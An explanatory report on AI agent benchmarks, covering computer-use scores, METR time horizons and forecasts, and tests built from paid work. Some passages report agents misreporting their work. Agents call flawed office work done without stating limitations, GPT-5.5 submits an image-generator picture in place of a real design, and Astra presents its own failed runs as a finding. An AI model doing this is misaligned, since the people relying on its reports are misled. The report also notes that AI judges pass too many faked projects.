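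Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of the tasks in a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). A more elaborate agent with extra tools reached 90.2%. Part of the rise since 2024 comes from longer attempts, because the first models were allowed 15 steps per task and Fable 5 was allowed 100. But Sonnet 4.5 still scored 42.9% when limited to 15 steps, three and a half times the 2024 record, so longer attempts don't explain most of the improvement.

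Models have improved most at finding the right place to click. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.4% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%, according to figures Kellogg transcribed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 short office tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint that agents had to do from screenshots alone. GPT-6 Astra and two other models scored 98%. The firm had planned to publish a benchmark but could not find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

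Agents that edited the files with code and had no browser scored 2 to 3 points higher on the same tasks, at a half to a third of the cost. Screen use may therefore matter less for office automation than it seems, at least where firms can give agents direct access to their files. It matters most for old or closed software that agents can't operate any other way.

Agents do less well on longer work. The 108 workflows in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expenses claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts to bank charges, finding employee details in an old report and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows in June. By November, the best strict result under comparable rules on Steel.dev's leaderboard was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1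 reached 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are not on the leaderboard.

Developers prefer to quote the partial score, which gives credit for each of the 27 or so checkpoints in a workflow. Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score of 66.9%. It got full marks on the 32% of workflows it finished, so it must have averaged about 51% on the rest. A half-completed visa application is worth less than half as much as a completed one, so the strict score is a better guide to whether an agent could do the job unsupervised.

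Speed is no longer the obstacle. OpenAI reports that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per workflow, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation that covers only the workflows that run offline. Cost was a serious obstacle in June, when Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computation per attempt, or some $350 per finished workflow. The software company Simular has since reported $15.70 per attempt and a 28.25% completion rate, or about $56 per finished workflow. That is within the range of what an office worker costs for an hour and a half, but it excludes the cost of finding and redoing the failures.

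*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to poor task management. The agents handled individual clicks well but dropped instructions, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. One agent noticed that a computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway. However, Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, scored more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that click mistakes were still an important cause of failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on the older OSWorld.

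### Where perception still falls short

Models are much better at reading documents than at interpreting scenes from the real world. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) report that the best agents now match human accuracy at answering questions about documents. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can read precise numbers from detailed scientific figures and rebuild a web app from screenshots. Models were poor at reading printed music until very recently. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 on a test of transcribing string quartets, where 1 is a perfect score.

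Models have also improved at counting, but they are still less reliable at it than people. Misread images caused most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*. Reading clocks was much harder for the models of 2025. On ClockBench, a test from that September, people read about 89% of clock faces correctly and the best model about 13%. Every model tested is now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to how Astra or Fable 5.2 would do.

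Current models still have trouble following a line by eye. Two of the 52 office tasks from Artificial Analysis require this, and they account for all the points Claude Opus 5.5 lost and more than 90% of those Astra lost. Models also had trouble with exact shapes in mid-2026, when agents in *OSWorld 2.0* read an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. They may be getting better at this, as Astra scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3% for Sol.

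People were far ahead of models on tasks that combine looking at images with investigation. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026) summarises a test in which a model might have to enlarge a blurry logo and then search the web to identify the brand. People scored 93.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.3% overall. No model scored more than 23.0% on the hardest level. In *AgentVista* (2026), where one task involves matching flooring styles across photos of a home renovation, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the models tested, with 27.3%. However, Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, and models became much better at using computer screens over the following year.

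A low score on an image test can reflect missing knowledge rather than poor visual perception. Gemini 3 Pro could name only 47.4% of the things pictured in WorldVQA, The Decoder reports, and models did worse on nature and culture than on brands and sports. That pattern looks more like gaps in knowledge, which many people share.

In late 2024, models were much worse than people at understanding long video. On HourVideo, a test with recordings of up to two hours, the best model answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% for people. Models have since become much better at using long inputs. On a test of finding the right passage among near-identical ones in very long texts, Astra scores 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for Sol. This skill may not carry over to video, where the important event might last only half a second.

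People also tend to notice when they can't make something out. In tests by Artificial Analysis, agents reported the work as done, without mentioning any limitation, in 349 of 400 finished office attempts that lost points. An employer can plan for an agent that misreads one figure in a hundred if it flags the doubtful ones, but if it sounds certain every time, a person has to check everything, which removes much of the saving.

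Agents can also fail because they act too slowly, even when they recognise everything correctly. In one *OSWorld 2.0* booking task, an advert drifts across the screen. The agent identifies the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A system that thinks for several seconds between observations cannot catch a falling cup either, and robots and drivers face this difficulty constantly.

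Because of these demands, the time a task takes a person predicts an agent's success less well when using a computer screen than in programming. Of the *OSWorld 2.0* workflows that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard.

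## How long a task AI can finish

The time a programming task takes a person predicts well whether an AI agent can complete it, but the relationship is weak for tasks done by operating a computer's screen. METR used this relationship to build the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Unlike exam scores, which stop at 100%, a time horizon can keep growing from minutes to months. Several mathematical forecasts of when AI could automate work therefore use it as an input.

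### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. The longest take about 30 hours. A computer scores all of them.

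METR then timed skilled people on the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR paid them bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools that the people had. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

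p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Under this formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the value of t at which (h/t)^β equals 4.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The factor of four between them means that β was about 1, so the odds of success were roughly h/t. For a five-minute task the odds were about 12 to 1, or 92%. For a four-hour task they were about 1 to 4, or 20%. To succeed 99% of the time, the model would have needed tasks of about 36 seconds, though that figure is a long extrapolation from the curve. METR doesn't publish 99%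 horizons, partly because a few broken tasks would distort them, but the calculation gives an idea of how much shorter a task must be when failure has serious consequences.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which an agent does much more reliably than others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps employers, because a firm can learn which tasks its agent does dependably.

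A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each fix exposes a new fault.

### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled just as fast. Models from before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute.

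Part of the improvement came from models getting better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers read a sample of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed attempts, though it gave up too early in half of them.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but progress since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 89 days. Much of the change came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

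Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at nearly every task in the set, and there were too few harder tasks to show where it would start to fail. METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

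METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal, 2026).

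| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023, history) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, history) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025, history) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025, history) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | January 2026 |
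| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | January 2026 |

The four older estimates predate a correction that METR made to its curve-fitting in March 2026.

It is unclear whether the new doubling time of 3.6 months is a further acceleration. In January, METR's estimates were already 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and the new figure lies between them. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months, though some press accounts say the original plot showed four. The new figure also fits the latest results. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

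### Extrapolating to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Increasing the horizon from 12 hours to 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 27 months from February 2026, until spring 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it would take 52 months, until mid-2030.

The date depends less on the starting point than on the required reliability. At the faster pace, starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12 moves the date to autumn 2028, and starting from 66 hours moves it to summer 2027. If β stayed at about 1, a 99% horizon would be about a hundred times shorter than a 50% horizon, so reaching a year of work at 99% reliability would take another 6.6 doublings. The date would then be spring 2030 at the faster pace and spring 2034 at the slower.

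All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant, which the past trend can't establish. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or an ever-accelerating curve. But a curve that will eventually level off also looks exponential early on, so the data could not show when a slowdown might begin.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers can increase their spending on one kind of training very quickly only while it is a small part of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on computation. Tenfold a year is a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure, so the predicted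 slowdown had not visibly arrived by then, though it still could in 2027.

The calculation also assumes that year-long tasks, like METR's shorter ones, have clear instructions and a result that someone can check. A year of real work usually includes changes of plan and disagreements about what the project is for.

Many jobs, however, contain no year-long tasks. A nurse's twelve-hour shift consists mostly of tasks that take minutes. Such a job requires a time horizon far shorter than a year, but it also requires reliability, physical skill and knowledge of the patients, which AI lacks and a longer time horizon would not provide.

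### Tasks that need judgment

METR has known from the start that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as needing to coordinate with others in real time or having a resource that can run out. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

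Models did worse on messier tasks than their length alone would predict, with each extra point of messiness lowering the success rate by roughly 8%. But they improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups from the start of 2023. This suggests that messiness delays automation by a fairly constant amount rather than blocking it, at least for moderately messy tasks. The 2025 tasks could not show whether the pattern extends to work like writing a research paper.

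The November update came closer to testing that, because it included tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would need many more.

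On the day METR published these results, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Lean's community certified it a day later. Finding the proof was surely harder for people than designing a useful AI test, which METR's staff do for a living, so difficulty for people can't explain why models managed one and not the other. A more likely explanation is that reinforcement learning suits verifiable tasks, and proving a theorem is verifiable while designing a useful test is not. This is only one comparison, though, and the judgment tasks are too new to show a trend. Models also scored close to zero on FrontierMath in 2024, and those scores didn't predict how they would do two years later.

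### How well the measure holds up

The long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and it estimated the rest. If these estimates were all off by the same proportion, it would matter little. For example, if every long task took half as long as METR thinks, the horizons of the best models would halve, which is less than four months of progress at the recent pace. Errors that grow with the length of the task would matter more, because they would change the doubling time itself.

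The original set also had few tasks of medium length. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that it had only six samples between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could have raised its time horizon without making it much better at anything else. The revised set is larger, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that it shares 155 tasks with the original, so it's not an independent check.

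Human time may also measure difficulty unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount every time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot.

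This mainly affects models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they question whether the same growth in the horizon will reflect the same improvement in ability on longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could flatten out again or suddenly start rising more steeply with task length. If it rose more steeply, steady improvement in ability would produce slower growth in the horizon, and the projected dates for a year of work would be too early.

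Outside software, the link between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it is often much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite two examples. METR found a low correlation on questions about videos, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a similar result for text-based job tasks. Where the link is weak, a time horizon is hard to interpret, because a model may fail at many five-minute tasks and succeed at many five-hour ones.

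Even where the method works, horizons and their growth rates depend on the field. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles and found it useful for ranking models, but concluded that the horizons are "benchmark-specific" summaries that depend on which people and tasks set the scale. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, gave a doubling time of roughly eight months. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon measured on well-specified software work therefore gives very little information about what AI can do in plumbing or law.

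### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work their own researchers handed to agents. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the horizon in Google's.

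Naam also compared the companies' internal figures with the best model available from any company on September 1, whose 80% horizon he put at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents inside the two companies reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because each compares the same model on a benchmark and at work.

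The companies' own reports describe agents as useful but uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of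 AI R&D", although parts of the work are becoming automated.

The same agent may sometimes complete several days' work but be dependable only on tasks of up to 12 minutes. OpenAI's 46% figure implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours on its internal tasks, about ten times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is four or five times the 80% horizon. The gap between benchmark and workplace is therefore probably closer to 15 times at 50% success, compared with 33 times at 80%. Naam's choice of the 80% level makes the gap look larger, though 80% is a reasonable standard for paid work.

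One objection Naam discusses to his argument is that some real tasks are impossible. METR made sure that a person could complete each of its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or to get an experiment to work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 15% of internal tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so with β at about 1, the measured 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of four, and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap at 80%, and why the gap is smaller at 50%.

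Familiarity with the project probably explains even more. The people METR timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own software issues as the staff who maintained the code. Researchers at OpenAI and Google presumably judge a task by how long it would take them, working in code they know well. A job that counts as ten minutes inside OpenAI might therefore count as one or two hours on METR's scale. Together with a modest share of impossible tasks, this difference could account for the whole gap.

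That would justify METR's measurements but not the way many people use them. An employer deciding whether to replace an experienced worker cares how long a task takes that worker, and by that standard agents are much further behind than the plot suggests.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic has published less about its internal use and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index Naam used to estimate horizons is also open to question, because a model can do well on it without having a long horizon on METR's tasks. But this could hardly cause a 33-fold error, because METR's own tests put Astra's horizon at about a working week.

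Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its size. A constant gap of 33 times would delay any forecast date by about five doublings, which is 18 months at the recent pace and just under three years at the older one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, dates extrapolated from METR's plot will be too early by much more than three years. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI reports that its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work. If the tasks get harder without getting longer, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

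## Tests built from paid work

Naam's comparison relies on data that OpenAI and Google collected about their own researchers. Outsiders who want to know how much paid work AI can do have to give it tasks themselves. Since 2025, several groups have built tests from commissioned work, or close imitations of it, because clients order things they need, such as a logo or a floor plan, and the price roughly indicates what the result is worth. Examiners, by contrast, choose questions partly because they are easy to mark.

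### Three designs

The best-known tests are the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; GDPval, from OpenAI; and APEX-Agents, from Mercor, which hires professionals to help train AI. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared all three for Epoch AI. Only the Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients. Experts devised the tasks for the other two.

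GDPval covers the widest range of work. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, chose 44 occupations with much digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. The tasks include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), so GDPval does test nurses' desk work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing occupations by their share of GDP. They think frontier models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks, so a test should concentrate on fields where the models will matter most, such as chip design. That makes sense for tracking frontier models, but a test of whether AI could do all human work should be as broad as possible.

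APEX-Agents covers only the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under EU law. The relevant files are mixed in with papers about another client and non-EU privacy laws. Business Ghana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* quotes Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, calling the test "very reflective of the real work that these people do". Brand and Burnham are less sure, because the test's developers used AI to help make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work.

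| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks devised by experts | 480 tasks devised by experts |
| Work covered | 23 kinds of freelance work, mostly visual or audio | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average human time | 29 hours (median 11.5) | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Trained evaluators | Experts in the field | An AI model |
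| Pass standard | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | Preferred to the professional's work, or tied with it | Contains the facts on an expert's list |
| Best score, February 2026 (history) | 4% | 74% | 30% |

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept 240 projects from a pool of about 550 samples and a few dozen projects from other sources. Together, the 240 projects took people more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The median project cost $200, but a few very large ones raised the average to $633.

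The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators open both sets of files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. They have to forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the freelancer's has similar ones.

Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agreed 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that their votes are accurate, because evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would reject almost everything and so agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every acceptance, and two of them re-evaluated 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections.

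In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the value of all 240, so they were cheaper than average.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Some accounts, including Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs*, give 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With so few projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's rate by nearly five points either way, but that is far too little to explain the rise.

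The agents also worked under much better conditions in 2026. In the first round of tests, they typically had an hour per project and little professional software, and an attempt cost $2.34 on average. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this helped, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

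An agent's set-up clearly affects its score. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked by typing commands and only two when it worked through the screen. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so better models probably account for much of the later rise. The agents are still handicapped by having to use free alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on their Linux desktops. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents has a similar problem, because it makes agents work with 79 special-purpose tools when they might do better with a few general ones.

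The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months means the odds of success doubled about every three months on average. If they kept doubling at that pace, following a logistic curve, the best rate would be about 36% in December 2026, pass 50% early in 2027 and reach 90% around the end of that year. These dates may well be too early, since part of the rise came from improvements to the set-up that nobody can repeat indefinitely. However, better models than Fable 5 now exist and would probably score higher. On computer use, one of the skills the projects demand most, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra averages 72.6% partial credit on *OSWorld 2.0*, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

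Cost could also slow adoption. If every project used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computation, more than the $633 a freelancer's project costs on average. The true figure is lower because most attempts finish under budget. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the one result in six that is good enough.

### One project from brief to verdict

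One of the ten public projects is an apartment redesign. The client supplied a scan of the official property plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. They wanted three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three realistic images and the 3D model behind them, and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. For the best layout, they also wanted plans of the lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes, and a drawing showing how to install the toilet. The property plan was metric, but the furniture layouts had to be in feet and inches. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

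GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model consisted of malformed, untextured blocks that a builder couldn't use. Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three AI systems, but the Center for AI Safety thinks a client wouldn't accept its work as finished.

An evaluator can catch a fake like this only by opening the 3D model, and AI judges are bad at that. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where its overall pass rate nearly matched that of human evaluators. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. APEX-Agents also relies on an AI judge, but checking a text for listed facts is much easier than inspecting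 a 3D model, so its scores are probably more trustworthy than this failure suggests.

Most rejections in 2025 were for much plainer faults. Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some submissions had more than one fault. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

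The faults were subtler by July 2026. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. A jeweller would notice this, but a customer might not.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

In February 2026 the best model scored 74% on GDPval and only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Task length doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though the index's average freelance project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones, so time horizons are a poor guide to this kind of work. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would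 have taken a person hours. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests, and its best score was less than half of GDPval's.

The kind of output probably matters much more. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, which models handle well, whereas freelancers in the Remote Labor Index delivered animations, 3D models, technical drawings and music. The index also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Its automation rate therefore probably understates how much of the freelance market AI could take over, at least for work that a freelancer can finish alone and deliver as a file.

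Both tests give the agent all the information it needs and very little else, so missing facts can't explain the gap between them. APEX-Agents is harder than GDPval, perhaps partly because the agent has to find the right documents among irrelevant ones. But a brief can contain every fact and still leave a lot unspecified. Mazeika and colleagues first tried marking projects against detailed checklists and found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

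The pass standards differ too. On GDPval, a model passes if the judge prefers its work to the professional's or calls it a tie, even if neither is good enough to send to a client. Two equally good professionals would each win about half of these comparisons, not counting ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% score combines 60% wins and 14% ties, so the judges preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's. For the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would match the first one's work from the brief alone. The rate is surely below 100%, because designers disagree about quality and the second freelancer couldn't ask the client anything. An agent could therefore equal a typical freelancer at an automation rate well below 100%.

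### Epoch AI's own staff work

Employers rarely buy work as self-contained projects, so Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff had done. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave agents three of these tasks, an attempt he described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed all three, though he expected AI to manage them by the end of the decade.

The October round was larger, with six models attempting 11 tasks covering graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

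In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the points on Epoch's marking scheme. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over a task. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics.

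Hong found that no model met the standard for an employee in the November round, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven tasks at one small research group can't represent office work in general. But nearly all of Epoch's work happens on a computer, and much of it is coding and analysis, which models do well. If models can't yet replace staff there, they probably can't replace staff in most other offices.

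Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Including the task with full marks would have raised the average only to about 68%.

A score of 65% doesn't show how close models are to doing the whole job. The remaining points may be the hardest, but a small improvement can also let models finish many more tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 on only 36% of attempts. If it improves to 99% on each requirement, it will meet all 20 on 82% of attempts. The share of finished work can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly, which may have begun to happen on the Remote Labor Index.

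Other office tests show the same gap between partial and complete success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks on which Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked whole files. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources, and these are the mistakes a busy manager is most likely to miss.

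### What the tests leave out

In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the instructions told agents "Do not ask any questions." That is fair when the brief is complete, but clients often don't know what they want until they see a first draft. The freelancer's final version may include changes the client asked for along the way, whereas the agent had to get everything right without feedback. The index also excludes tutoring, customer service and other work that mainly involves dealing with people. It is hard to say whether these choices make agents look better or worse overall. Agents might do well with a patient client who answered their questions, but the test didn't include one.

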